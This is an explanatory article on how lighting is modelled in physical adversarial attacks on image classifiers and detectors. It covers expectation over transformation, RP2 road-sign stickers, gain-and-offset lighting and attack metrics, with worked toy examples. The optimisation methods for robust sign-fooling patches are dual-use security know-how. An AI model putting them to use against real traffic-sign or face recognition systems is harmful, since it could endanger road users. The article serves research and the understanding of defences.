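# Photometric models in physical adversarial attacks: expectation over transformation and the limits of linear lighting

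## From a digital pattern to a camera image

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Much of the research concerns two kinds of vision model. Classifiers name the main object in an image, and detectors find and name every object in a scene. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) describes a model M that labels a clean image C correctly, so M(C) = y_true. An adversarial example A looks the same as C to a person, yet M(A) ≠ y_true. The attacker calculates which small change to each pixel will raise the model's error, so these changes do far more harm than random noise, even when the noise is much larger.

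A physical adversarial example is a real object or pattern, such as a sticker on a stop sign or a printed spectacle frame, that causes a vision model to err after a camera captures it. In *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022) distinguish digital attacks, which change pixels after the camera has formed the image, from physical attacks, which change the object beforehand. A physical attacker chooses the ink but does not directly control the pixel values. Everything between the ink and the stored image shifts brightness and colour. These shifts are photometric transformations, which change pixel values rather than position or shape.

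Researchers simulate these shifts when they design and test patterns. Most use the global affine lighting model, which multiplies every pixel value in the pattern by one gain and adds one offset. If this model matches real photographs poorly, simulated results can overstate or understate a threat.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, a survey, call the whole route "virtual-real-virtual" and write it as

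x_adv = x + R(M(δ), c)

Here x is the clean input, δ is the digital pattern, M is now the manufacturing step that turns the pattern into an object, and R is the re-sampling step, in which a camera photographs that object under conditions c. The plus sign is imprecise, since a sticker covers what lies under it. The attack is difficult because the designer chooses δ but the model receives R(M(δ), c). Both steps tend to remove faint changes, which is why most physical attacks use bold patches.

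### From stored colour to reflected light

A digital pattern is a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers for red, green and blue. The light these numbers represent is not proportional to their values, because the usual colour standard, sRGB, stores brightness along a curve. On a scale from 0 to 1, halving the values of a white pixel from 1 to 0.5 gives a grey with only about a fifth of the light.

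A printer reproduces the digital pattern with less contrast, because paper does not reflect all the light that falls on it and black ink still reflects some. It replaces colours too vivid for its inks with the nearest ones they can make. The result also depends on the machine and the material. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) found that the colours of its 3D-printed objects varied from one print to the next. Printing damages faint patterns most. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) tested changes of 2 to 16 levels out of 255 on six printed images. The standard attacks failed once printed, and the paper identifies printing distortion as the major obstacle. A display also has a limited colour range, but it emits its own light, and room light reflecting off the glass brightens its dark areas.

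Next, light falls on the surface. Its strength and colour at each point depend on the lamp or the sky, the angle of the surface and any shadows. The surface sends back a fixed fraction of each colour, its albedo, and may add a shiny reflection on top. For pixel p and colour channel c, the light that reaches the sensor is

E_c(p) = L_c(p) × ρ_c(p) + H_c(p)

where L is the illumination, ρ the albedo and H the glare. *Weakly-supervised Single-view Image Relighting* (2023) uses this form, with a highlight term that depends on where the viewer stands. Glare can therefore slide across a sign as a car drives past, while the product L × ρ on a matt surface stays put. *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) restricts its version of the extra term to zero or above, on the ground that highlights mostly add light.

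Dimming the light preserves a pattern's relative contrast, while glare reduces it. Suppose white paper has an albedo of 0.9 and black ink 0.05. Under light of strength 1 they reflect 0.9 and 0.05, a ratio of 18 to 1. Halving the light leaves that ratio unchanged. If the light stays at strength 1 but glare adds 0.1 to both values, they become 1.0 and 0.15, and the ratio drops below 7 to 1.

Multiplying channel by channel is an approximation. *Physics-based Shading Reconstruction for Intrinsic Image Decomposition* (2020) derives the product by assuming that the sensor responds in proportion to light and that each colour filter passes only a narrow band of wavelengths. Real filters pass broad bands, so two inks that match in daylight can look different under a street lamp.

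### From light to stored values

The rest of the process happens inside the camera. *Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio, Kelly et al., 2021) describes the usual steps, though manufacturers vary the order and keep many details secret.

The lens delivers less light to the edges of the frame, and the camera compensates with a stored correction mask. Each photodiode on the sensor converts light into charge until it is full. Any further light goes unrecorded, which is one source of clipping. Each pixel sits behind a single red, green or blue filter, and the same ink produces different raw values on different sensor models because their filters differ. The camera multiplies the signal by a gain, which also amplifies the noise. Automatic exposure depends on the brightness of the scene, so the same sign under the same light can come out darker against a bright sky than against a hedge.

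The image processor subtracts the sensor's small reading in total darkness, fills in the two missing colours at each pixel from its neighbours, and applies white balance by dividing each colour channel by an estimate of the light's colour. This removes the tint if one lamp lights everything and the estimate is right, but no single division can correct both halves of a sign when one is lit by sun and the other by blue skylight. A 3×3 matrix then converts the camera's own colours into standard ones, as *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) describes. Each output colour is a weighted sum of the three inputs, so extra red light also alters the green and blue values.

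Up to here the colour steps mostly multiply and add. Then comes a curve. *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* (2017) gives one common form, gamma compression:

p' = A × p^γ, with A > 0 and 0 < γ < 1

With A = 1 and γ = 0.45, an extra 0.1 of light raises a dark pixel at 0.1 by about 0.13 and a bright pixel at 0.8 by only about 0.05. Manufacturers add their own tone curves and colour tables, and some sell the same camera with more vivid settings in some regions than in others. Noise reduction may smooth away fine detail. Finally, the camera usually rounds each channel from 1,024 or more levels at the sensor to 256, and compresses the file.

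Leaving out the colour matrix, the noise and the compression, the stored value is

v'_c(p) = f(g_c × E_c(p))

where g_c is the combined gain for the channel and f is the camera response, the curve by which the camera turns light into stored pixel values.

### Two meanings of "linear"

Papers on physical attacks often call a lighting model "linear", and the word covers two separate properties. A model has the straight-line property if the new value of a pixel is a gain times its old value plus an offset. It has the uniform property if the same rule applies at every pixel. The global affine model, v' = αv + β with one α and one β, needs both. (A mathematician would call it affine, since β need not be zero.)

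Four pixels are enough to pull the properties apart.

| Case | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Straight-line? | Uniform? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pattern | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | | |
| Gain 0.5 and offset 0.1 everywhere | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | yes | yes |
| Shadow halves pixels 3 and 4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | yes | no |
| Overexposure doubles all, with a ceiling of 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | no | yes |

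In the shadow case, each pixel is still scaled by a gain, but no single gain and offset fits all four pixels. Pixels 1 and 2 are unchanged, so α must be 1 and β must be 0, which predicts 0.6 for pixel 3 instead of the actual 0.3. The shadow also reverses the order of pixels 2 and 3. In the overexposed case, the same rule applies to every pixel, but its graph is not a straight line.

Shadow and overexposure also do different kinds of damage. If the designer raises pixel 3 of the original pattern from 0.6 to 0.8, the shadowed version rises from 0.3 to 0.4, which is half the original change. The overexposed version stays at 1.0, so the change is lost. In the equations above, illumination or glare that varies from place to place breaks the uniform property, and the curve f can break the straight-line property.

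Papers use "linear" in both senses. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of patches on traffic signs, fits one α and one β to each sign and calls this a linear transform, which is linear in both senses. *On Brightness Agnostic Adversarial Examples Against Face Recognition Systems* (Singh, Momiyama and colleagues, 2021) contrasts "linear" brightness changes with its own "non-linear" ones, which multiply the pixels inside a randomly placed rectangle by an extra factor. Each pixel is still just multiplied by a gain, but the gain is no longer uniform across the image, so "non-linear" here does not refer to a camera curve.

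### How researchers measure an attack

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases in which the pattern causes the intended error. For detectors, Hingun and colleagues count only the signs that the detector finds without the patch:

ASR = (signs found without the patch and lost with it) / (signs found without the patch)

A sign counts as lost if the detector misses it or gives it the wrong class. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of all real objects that the detector misses, including those it would have missed anyway, so it can differ widely from the attack success rate (ASR). On a version of the benchmark that groups signs by shape, the detector Faster R-CNN missed 20.2% of signs with no patch and 50.5% with a 10-by-10-inch patch, while the ASR was 39.2%. Quoting the 50.5% as the effect of the patch would overstate it, because that figure includes the detector's ordinary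 mistakes.

Both rates depend on how confident the detector must be and how closely its box must overlap the true one. Mean average precision (mAP) covers a range of confidence cut-offs instead of relying on one. Precision is the share of the detector's detections that are right, and recall is the share of real objects it finds. For one class of object, average precision summarises how precision changes as a lower confidence cut-off raises recall. mAP averages this over the classes, and often over several overlap cut-offs. A successful attack raises ASR and FNR and lowers mAP. False alarms also lower mAP but don't affect ASR or FNR.

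Which errors count as a successful attack needs checking in every paper. Athalye and colleagues made a 3D-printed turtle designed to be classified as a rifle. In 100 photographs, the classifier labeled it a rifle in 82, gave another wrong label in 16, and labeled it a turtle in 2. The attack success rate (ASR) is therefore 82% if only "rifle" counts and 98% if any wrong label does.

### Do physical examples matter?

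The question arose because early experiments gave conflicting results. Kurakin and colleagues printed altered images on an office printer, photographed them by hand with a phone in normal indoor light, and ran the cropped photographs through the Inception v3 classifier. They did not try to make the alterations robust to this process. With the simplest attack and changes of at most 16 levels out of 255, the classifier correctly identified only 36.4% of the photographed adversarial images, against 79.8% of the photographed clean ones. More refined attacks lost more of their effect when photographed. One that reduced the classifier's accuracy to 1% on the digital files left it 60% accurate on the photographs.

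They also measured a destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial images that the model labels correctly after a change to the image. Artificial changes of brightness and contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the images from two of the attacks and fewer than 20% from the third. Blur, noise and compression destroyed up to 80–90% of the images from the iterative attacks. These results suggested that lighting mattered little, but the photographs were taken in ordinary rooms with the camera facing the page, and the artificial changes did not include shadows or highlights.

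Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, replied that a moving car's camera views a sign from many distances. They printed altered stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 m and 1.5 m. For one attack on the YOLO detector, the destruction rate (the share of adversarial images that stopped working once photographed) rose from 32% at 0.5 m to 86% at 1.5 m. They suggested that adversarial examples might be only "a curiosity with little practical impact" if nobody could make ones that work under most viewing conditions.

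The evidence did not fully support the paper's title. At 1.5 m the detector found only 28% of the unaltered signs, so an attack had few detections to prevent. One attack on a classifier grew stronger with distance. The angle test was small, and no test isolated the effect of lighting.

Within about a week, on 17 July 2017, OpenAI published a response, *Robust adversarial inputs* (Athalye, 2017). Athalye conceded that an ordinary adversarial image could fail at a zoom of just 1.002, but showed images that kept fooling the classifier across random scales, rotations and changes in brightness. The method became expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimises one pattern for its average effect over randomly sampled simulated viewing conditions.

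*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that signs built to fool a classifier on cropped images did not fool YOLO or Faster R-CNN, and listed illumination among the distortions a physical pattern would have to survive. Two months later Lu, Sibai and Fabry, who had co-written that paper, designed patterns to fool detectors in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017). Three patterns worked reliably when pasted digitally into video. When they were printed and mounted on a real signpost, two fooled Faster R-CNN only occasionally. The third, which was much more extreme, did better, though Lu and his colleagues acknowledged that poor contrast with a tree behind it might have helped. To imitate lighting, they had scaled the pattern by one average intensity per sign, a single gain that does not model shadow, glare or the camera's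 response curve.

Results on commercial cars suggest that neither camp was entirely right. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published sign-hiding attacks on four commercial car models. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack and car, but in the other two they could work every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, against an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The researchers had no access to the cars' recognition models, so lighting is only one of several possible causes of the failures. Another is that these systems keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it, so a hiding attack has to succeed at every moment when a detection could occur. An attack success rate (ASR) computed frame by frame does not account for this.

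## How expectation over transformation works

*Adversarial Camouflage* (2026), a paper on attacks against face recognition, describes expectation over transformation (EOT) as the standard pipeline for physical adversarial attacks. An ordinary attack searches for a pattern that works on one image. EOT instead searches for a pattern that works across random changes, such as a turn, a zoom or a shift in brightness. It draws these changes from a transformation distribution, the set of simulated changes together with their probabilities.

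### From one image to a distribution

In an ordinary targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong label in advance. The classifier assigns a probability P(y | x) to each label y for an image x. Given a clean image x and a target label y_t, the attacker looks for a new image x′ that solves

maximise log P(y_t | x′), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ < ε

with every pixel of x′ between 0 and 1. The double bars measure the size of the change, and ε is a limit that keeps it hard to see.

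The search uses the gradient, which measures how fast the log-probability rises as each pixel's value rises. In *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*, Athalye starts from x and repeatedly adds a small multiple of the gradient, each time moving any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit. He applies this to a photograph of a cat, with "guacamole" as the target and changes of at most 2 levels out of 255. After 100 steps, the Inception v3 classifier gave "guacamole" a probability above 99%. The attack no longer worked when Athalye rotated the picture by 22.5 degrees.

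Rotated images never entered the objective, so the search had no reason to find anything sturdier. EOT puts them in. Write t for one transformation and T for the transformation distribution. The problem that Athalye and colleagues solve is

maximise E[log P(y_t | t(x′))], subject to E[d(t(x′), t(x))] < ε

where E is the average over transformations t drawn from T, and d is a measure of visible difference. The classifier now receives t(x′), the transformed pattern, instead of x′ itself. One pattern has to serve for every t, because nobody can reprint a sticker each time the sun goes in.

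The limit on visible change also applies after the transformation. For a 3D object, x is a texture, a flat sheet of colour that software wraps around the shape, and t(x) is a picture of the object from some angle. Two textures can differ greatly in places that few views show, so Athalye and colleagues limit the average difference between the pictures rather than between the textures. They measure it in LAB, a colour space in which equal distances look roughly equal to a person. LAB distance is a common stand-in for human judgement, though they didn't ask people to compare the images.

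Enforcing that limit exactly would mean projecting the pattern back into a region of complicated shape after every step. They turn it into a penalty instead, which gives the Lagrangian form:

maximise E[log P(y_t | t(x′)) − λ × ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂]

The number λ controls how strongly visible change is penalized. A large λ gives a fainter pattern and usually a weaker attack. No formula gives the λ that matches a given ε, so it has to be found by trial and error. For the 3D objects, they tried four values per object and target, and report keeping the smallest λ that still fooled the classifier on more than 90% of 100 fresh transformations. The largest such λ should give the faintest pattern, so "smallest" may be a slip.

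The objective averages log-probabilities, which can favour a different pattern than averaging probabilities would. Suppose one pattern gets a target probability of 0.9 in bright light and 0.1 in dim light, while another gets 0.5 in both. Their average probabilities are equal, but their average log-probabilities are about −1.20 and −0.69. EOT therefore favours the even pattern, because the logarithm heavily penalises a near-total failure under any condition. Not every later version keeps the logarithm. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), which designs patches for the edges of traffic signs, minimises the classifier's average confidence in the true class and accepts any wrong label. It still averages gradients over a batch of random rotations, scalings and brightness changes.

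### A toy pattern under two lights

A single grey sticker is enough to see the averaging at work. Let its printed value be v, between 0 and 1, and let the camera store αv, where the gain α is 1 at noon and 0.5 at dusk. Suppose an invented classifier with only two labels gives the attacker's label the probability

P = exp(−20 × (αv − 0.4)²)

This classifier is easiest to fool when the stored value is 0.4, and the attack succeeds whenever P is above 0.5.

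| How the designer chose v | v | P at noon | P at dusk | Average log P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noon only | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.45 | −0.40 |
| Dusk only | 0.80 | 0.04 | 1.00 | −1.60 |
| Average of both (EOT) | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.60 | −0.32 |
| Best worst case | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.36 |

The noon pattern is perfect at noon and fails at dusk. The averaged pattern gives up some strength at noon and succeeds in both.

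Gradient ascent finds this value. The slope of log P with respect to v is −40α(αv − 0.4). At v = 0.4 the slope is 0 for noon and +4 for dusk, an average of +2. With a step size of 0.02, v moves to 0.44, then 0.46, then 0.47, and settles at 0.48, where the noon slope of −3.2 and the dusk slope of +3.2 cancel.

The averaged sticker works at any gain from about 0.45 to 1.22, which includes all the light levels between noon and dusk. The noon sticker works from about 0.53 to 1.47, so it would do better under a very bright lamp. With only one value to adjust, EOT has shifted the working range towards the conditions in the distribution without widening it. A real pattern has thousands of pixels, which give it far more room to satisfy several conditions at once.

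The toy model also exaggerates how easily changes in lighting defeat ordinary adversarial patterns. When Kurakin and colleagues artificially changed brightness and contrast, most of their adversarial examples made without EOT still fooled the classifier. Rotation and zoom do more harm, and the case for EOT was based on them from the start.

### Estimating the average

A distribution over continuous angles, distances and light levels contains endlessly many transformations, so nobody can compute the average exactly. EOT estimates it. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, which gives

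∇E[log P(y_t | t(x′))] ≈ (1/n) × [∇log P(y_t | t₁(x′)) + … + ∇log P(y_t | tₙ(x′))]

for n transformations drawn at random from T. Each step of the optimisation then goes as follows.

1. Draw n transformations.
2. Apply each one to the current pattern and run the classifier on the result.
3. Trace each gradient back through the classifier, and then through the transformation, to the pixels of the pattern.
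4. Average the gradients, move the pattern a little in that direction, and clip its values to the range 0 to 1.

For the next step, draw again.

Backpropagating the gradient to the pattern requires a transformation with usable derivatives. For a brightness change t(x′) = αx′ + β, the gradient with respect to the pattern x′ is α times the gradient with respect to the transformed image, and the offset β does not affect this factor. The image of a 3D object has a similar form, a matrix times the texture plus a background, so the same method applies.

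Drawing new transformations throughout the optimization matters because a pattern optimized for a short, fixed list of conditions can work under those conditions without becoming robust to nearby ones. In an early version of their paper, Athalye and colleagues tried three ways to make a picture of a tabby cat pass for an "oil filter" at every zoom from 1× to 5×. The ordinary attack worked only at 1×. An attack optimized for five fixed zooms (1×, 2×, 3×, 4× and 5×) worked at those five but failed in between. EOT, which sampled zooms from the whole range, produced an image that worked throughout.

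Computation limits how many samples each step can use. Athalye used 10 random rotations per step, of up to 45 degrees either way, raised the limit on pixel changes to 8 levels out of 255, and ran 300 steps. The new cat picture kept its "guacamole" label at all 301 angles tested across that range. In the 3D experiments, each new view had to be rendered, so Athalye and colleagues used batches of 40 views and reused up to 80% of each batch in the next step.

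Small batches give noisy steps. In the toy example, at the best value of 0.48, a single noon sample would move v to 0.416, where the dusk attack fails again. Averaging n independent samples divides the variance of the estimate by n, and reused views help less because they aren't independent of the last step's. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) also used the averaged gradient to test defences that randomly transform each input before classifying it, where the gradient from a single random draw is misleading. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) notes that, for such defences, these sampled gradients are correct on average but can have high variance. Its attack therefore keeps only the sign of each gradient and carries momentum over from earlier steps.

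### What the experiments found

Athalye and colleagues tested the method on flat images, simulated 3D objects and two printed objects, always against Inception v3 and with target labels chosen at random. Their main measure, adversariality, is an attack success rate (ASR) that counts only classifications as the target label.

For flat images, they took the first 1,000 pictures in the ImageNet validation set, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and made one adversarial version of each. The distribution included rescaling between 0.9 and 1.4 times, rotation of up to 22.5 degrees either way, shifts in position, random noise, and slight lightening or darkening. They then drew 1,000 new transformations for each image. Mean adversariality was 96.4%, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points between images. The classifier correctly classified 70.0% of the transformed originals and 0.9% of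 the transformed adversarial images.

Simulated objects were harder to attack than flat images. The experiment used 10 digital models, including a barrel, a dog, a sofa and a taxi, and gave each 20 random targets, for 200 textures in total. The views covered every rotation and a range of camera distances and plain background colours. Over 100 new views of each texture, mean adversariality was 83.4%, with a standard deviation of 21.7 points. Most textures did very well, but a minority did badly enough to lower the mean. The visible change per pixel, measured in LAB, was also about a hundred times as large as for the flat images, because a texture needs a stronger pattern to work from the front, the back and underneath.

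Both of these tests draw their new transformations from the same distribution that the optimisation used, so they show that the optimisation worked for that distribution. Only the printed objects provide evidence of whether it resembles real conditions, such as a room with a window and a phone camera.

For the physical objects, the team added camera noise, lighting changes and errors in printed colour to the distribution of transformations, and had a turtle and a baseball made on a commercial colour 3D printer. Without the adversarial texture, the classifier recognised both objects in every photograph. With it, the classifier labelled the turtle as the target "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs and the baseball as the target "espresso" in 59 of 100. The photographer walked around the objects and moved them up and down, and the researchers avoid calling these viewpoints random.

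When the attack missed its target label, the classifier often chose a related one. For the turtle, the most common label after "rifle" was "revolver", followed by "holster" and "assault rifle". For the baseball, the misses were often "coffee" or "bakery".

These are strong results for a first attempt, but they come from only two objects. Even if the 100 photographs were independent, each percentage would have an uncertainty of 8 to 10 points, and photographs of one object from neighbouring angles are not independent. The 23-point difference between the turtle and the baseball could come from the shape, the target label or the print. Subtracting 59 or 82 from 83.4 does not give the digital-to-physical gap either, because the simulated objects had a narrower distribution and mostly different shapes and targets.

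### What the average does not promise

Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can specify the true distribution of physical conditions without a perfect model of the physics. They therefore optimise over a proxy, which they call a "crude approximation" of rendering and capture. EOT gives no guarantee for images outside the chosen distribution. The photographs suggest that the proxy was good enough for those two objects in the places where the team photographed them. For more assurance, Athalye and colleagues suggest having a specialist model the conditions more precisely.

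This happens to the sticker from the toy example, which works at noon and dusk. At a gain of 0.3, say under a street lamp, its probability falls to 0.27 and the attack fails, though nothing in the optimisation had indicated that it would.

A wider distribution of transformations generally requires a more visible pattern, because the pattern must work under more conditions. In the extreme case where the transformation replaces every pixel with a random value, no pattern can work. EOT can also fail when the limit on visible change is too tight.

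An attack with high average success over a distribution can also fail in parts of it. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues, 2020) extends EOT to produce whole regions of transformations over which an attack succeeds at least 90% of the time. On a network that reads handwritten digits, with rotation, scaling and shear as the transformations, the method found 24 such regions, with average success of 95.5%. The paper also measures success in the corner of each region nearest the unaltered image, a box with sides a tenth as long as the region's. Success was below 50% in 14 of the 24 corners, and zero in 9 of those.

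They conclude that a "significant part" of such a region can be much less robust than the rest, though the weak part is somewhat smaller than that suggests. With three parameters, a box with sides one tenth as long as the region's takes up a thousandth of its volume, so total failure there lowers the average success rate by only 0.1 percentage points. A high average therefore can't reveal the failure. But the weak corners were the mildest changes, closest to an ordinary upright view. If real conditions cluster there, a pattern with a simulated success rate of 95% could fail most of the time.

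Dimitrov and colleagues' method proves that an attack works throughout a region. It fits a box around a set of successful attacks and uses a verifier, a program that computes bounds on a network's output, to check whether the network assigns the target label everywhere in the box. If the verifier cannot prove this, the method shrinks the box and tries again. In the same digit test it produced 44 proven regions. However, their largest network had about 62,000 neurons, and they say verification does not yet scale to networks for ImageNet-sized problems. The lighting changes were also small. Contrast varied by at most 10% on digits and 1% on small colour photographs, whereas the range for the printed turtle included light at half and at double strength. The proof covers only simulated changes, so it does not cover a shadow that the simulation leaves out.

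*Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2022) reports that some transformations still defeated its 3D objects after EOT. Its alternative, maxima over transformation (MaxOT), still samples transformations, but instead of averaging over them, it searches at each stage for the ones that hurt the attack most and adjusts the object to withstand those. In the toy example, this gives v = 0.53, with a probability of 0.70 at both noon and dusk. The worst case improves from 0.60 to 0.70, while the average gets slightly worse. MaxOT's guarantee is no stronger than EOT's, since the search can miss a bad transformation and covers only simulated ones.

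### Sampling real photographs

If the trouble is a crude simulation, one answer is to simulate less. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, objected that EOT's synthetic transformations "may miss physical effects". Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), optimises stickers for a road sign over photographs of the real sign, taken at different distances and angles and in different light. It minimises

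λ‖m·δ‖ + NPS + E[J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(m·δ)), y*)]

Here xᵢ is one of the photographs and δ is the pattern. The mask m confines the pattern to chosen patches of the sign, and Tᵢ moves and rotates the pattern to match the sign's position in the photograph. J is the loss, which is low when the classifier f gives the target label y*. NPS penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The last term is an average, as in EOT, but much of its variation comes from real photographs.

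So RP2 samples lighting through photographs, whereas EOT models it. The replacement is only partial, because Eykholt and colleagues also add synthetic crops, brightness changes and shifts of position to the photographs. More important, the photographs show the sign without its stickers, and the optimiser adds the pattern δ digitally, so the real light in xᵢ does not affect δ. Suppose a black sticker lowers a pixel from 0.6 to 0.1 in full light. At half the light, with a camera that responds in proportion, it lowers the pixel from 0.3 to 0.05, a change of 0.25 instead of 0.5. One fixed δ is therefore wrong for at least one of the two photographs unless Tᵢ also adjusts brightness, and the example the researchers give for Tᵢ is rotation.

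Athalye and colleagues objected that RP2 needs someone to take and prepare many photographs for each adversarial example, which may be expensive or impossible for some objects. They also objected that it has no obvious extension to three dimensions, where there is no simple way to paste a change of texture into an existing photograph. Like a set of simulations, a set of photographs covers only the conditions someone included, so it leaves out dusk if nobody photographed the sign then.

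RP2 worked well on full-sized signs. The attack on LISA-CNN, a classifier trained to recognize 17 kinds of American road sign, aimed to make it classify a stop sign as "Speed Limit 45". The team photographed each altered sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet away. A printed poster covering the sign and abstract black and white stickers each succeeded in all 15, and stickers imitating graffiti succeeded in 10. Against a second classifier, trained mostly on German signs, the abstract stickers succeeded in 12 of 15.

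They then filmed the signs from a car moving at up to 20 miles an hour and classified every tenth frame. The poster succeeded in 100% of the frames. The abstract stickers succeeded in 84.8% against LISA-CNN and 87.5% against the second classifier.

In all these tests a person cropped each image to the sign by hand before classification. When the team cropped less exactly, targeted success for the abstract stickers averaged 70% on LISA-CNN and 60% on the other classifier, so the cropping accounts for a noticeable part of the result. Eykholt and colleagues did not control the ambient light, which varied from indoor to outdoor. The stickers evidently still worked under some changes in lighting, but distance, angle and light all changed together, so we can't tell from the figures how much the real photographs helped with light.

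## The global gain-and-offset model of lighting

Eykholt and colleagues added the same digital sticker to bright and dim photographs, so its colours never responded to the light. The obvious repair is to lighten or darken the sticker before adding it. The global affine lighting model does this with one gain and one offset for the whole pattern:

v' = αv + β

Here v is a stored pixel value between 0 and 1, and v' is the value after the simulated lighting change. A designer who uses EOT draws a new α and β for each simulated view. According to *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), patch designers have usually included random brightness and contrast changes since Brown and colleagues published their early adversarial patch.

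### What the two numbers stand for

The gain α mostly represents the amount of light relative to the camera's exposure. Sunlight can be more than a hundred times brighter than office light, but automatic exposure removes most of that difference, so α only has to cover what is left.

The offset stands for light that reaches the lens without taking on the pattern's colours, such as haze in the air or an even sheen on glossy paper. Haze also lowers the gain, because it blocks some of the light from the sign. If a share t gets through and the haze has brightness A, the camera receives tE + (1 − t)A instead of E. Neither haze nor sheen can make the offset negative, so a negative β has to come from the camera, for example from processing that deepens the shadows.

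The per-channel version gives red, green and blue their own numbers:

v'_c = α_c × v_c + β_c

Gains of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8 turn a neutral grey of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) into (0.6, 0.5, 0.4), roughly the effect of an orange lamp that white balance fails to correct. The gain-and-offset model also covers errors in printed colour. Earlier work on printed spectacle frames used a colour map to predict the printer's output, but Athalye and colleagues randomised the colours because their prints varied.

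Papers often speak of "brightness" and "contrast" rather than gain and offset. Brightness is usually a multiplier, though some authors add it. Contrast usually stretches or squeezes the values around their mean m:

v' = c(v − m) + m = cv + (1 − c)m

This is also a gain and an offset, but the two depend on each other. With c = 0.8 and m = 0.5, black rises to 0.1 and white falls to 0.9, which looks like light haze. Two such changes in a row also give a single gain and offset, so a designer can combine ink error, haze and exposure into one pair of numbers per channel, as long as no intermediate value is clipped at the maximum.

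For the printed turtle and baseball, Athalye and colleagues drew the gain from 0.5 to 2.0 and the offset from −0.15 to 0.15. A pixel stored as 0.4 can then become nearly black, at 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.05, or nearly white, at 2.0 × 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.95. Each channel also gets its own gain of 0.7 to 1.3 and its own offset of up to 0.15 either way. Gains between 0.5 and 2.0 are equally likely, so two draws in three brighten the pattern. A pixel at 0.8 exceeds 1 in half of the draws even before the offset, and clipping, which a later section covers, then removes its detail.

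### When one multiplier is exact

The gain-and-offset model adjusts stored pixel values, but light changes the sensor signal before the camera applies its tone curve. Under some conditions, a change of light still multiplies the stored values by a single factor.

Suppose that the light L is uniform, there is no glare, and the camera's curve is a pure power law with a gamma of 2.2. (The 2.2 is the inverse of the exponent of about 0.45 in the earlier formula for gamma compression.) With camera gain g and albedo ρ, the stored value is

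v = (g × L × ρ)^(1/2.2)

Now multiply the light by k:

v' = (k × g × L × ρ)^(1/2.2) = k^(1/2.2) × v

The multiplier does not depend on albedo, so every pixel changes by the same factor. Halving the light gives α = 0.5^(1/2.2), or about 0.73, with β = 0.

A gain of 0.5 on stored values therefore corresponds to about 22% of the original light, rather than half, and a gain of 2.0 corresponds to about 4.6 times the original. The range for the turtle spans a 21-fold change in light. The range of 0.8 to 1.2 used in several later papers spans only about 0.6 to 1.5 times the original light.

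The official sRGB curve differs slightly from a pure power law. Above the darkest tones, it raises the light to the power 1/2.4, multiplies by 1.055 and subtracts 0.055. Halving the light then gives v' = 0.75v − 0.014, which is still exactly affine. Only power curves (with or without an added constant) and logarithmic curves behave this way. For a logarithmic curve, a change of light is a pure offset. The S-shaped tone curves that many manufacturers add do not, so for their cameras the gain-and-offset rule is an approximation even under perfectly uniform light.

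When the colour of the light changes, so that each channel's light is scaled by its own factor, the per-channel rule is exact only if the camera also keeps the channels separate. The camera's 3×3 colour matrix mixes them, so the rule remains exact after this step only when the light dims by the same factor in every channel.

*Invisible Perturbations* (Sayles, Hooda and colleagues, 2020) models the addition of light separately from gamma correction. The attack lights an object with LEDs that flicker too fast for people to notice but leave coloured stripes in a camera image. The simulation undoes the gamma of 2.2, adds the LED light to the room light, and then reapplies the gamma, because light adds up at the sensor, before the camera applies gamma.

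### What glare does to the rule

Glare is the easiest way to see the difference. In this example, glare adds 0.05 to the light from every point, on a scale where 1 is the most the camera can record, and the gamma is still 2.2. The table shows the effect on four patches of a pattern.

| Light from the patch | Stored value, no glare | Stored value, glare | Rise | Prediction of v' = 0.87v + 0.13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
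| 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.77 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.96 |

The camera's curve is steepest near black, so the stored value rises by 0.13 for the dark patch but only 0.03 for the mid-bright patch, and no single offset fits both.

Lowering the gain as well removes most of this error. The last column uses the gain and offset that best fit the four patches, and its worst error is about 0.02, or five levels out of 255. The affine rule is therefore a fairly close approximation for an even sheen of this size, though it is not exact.

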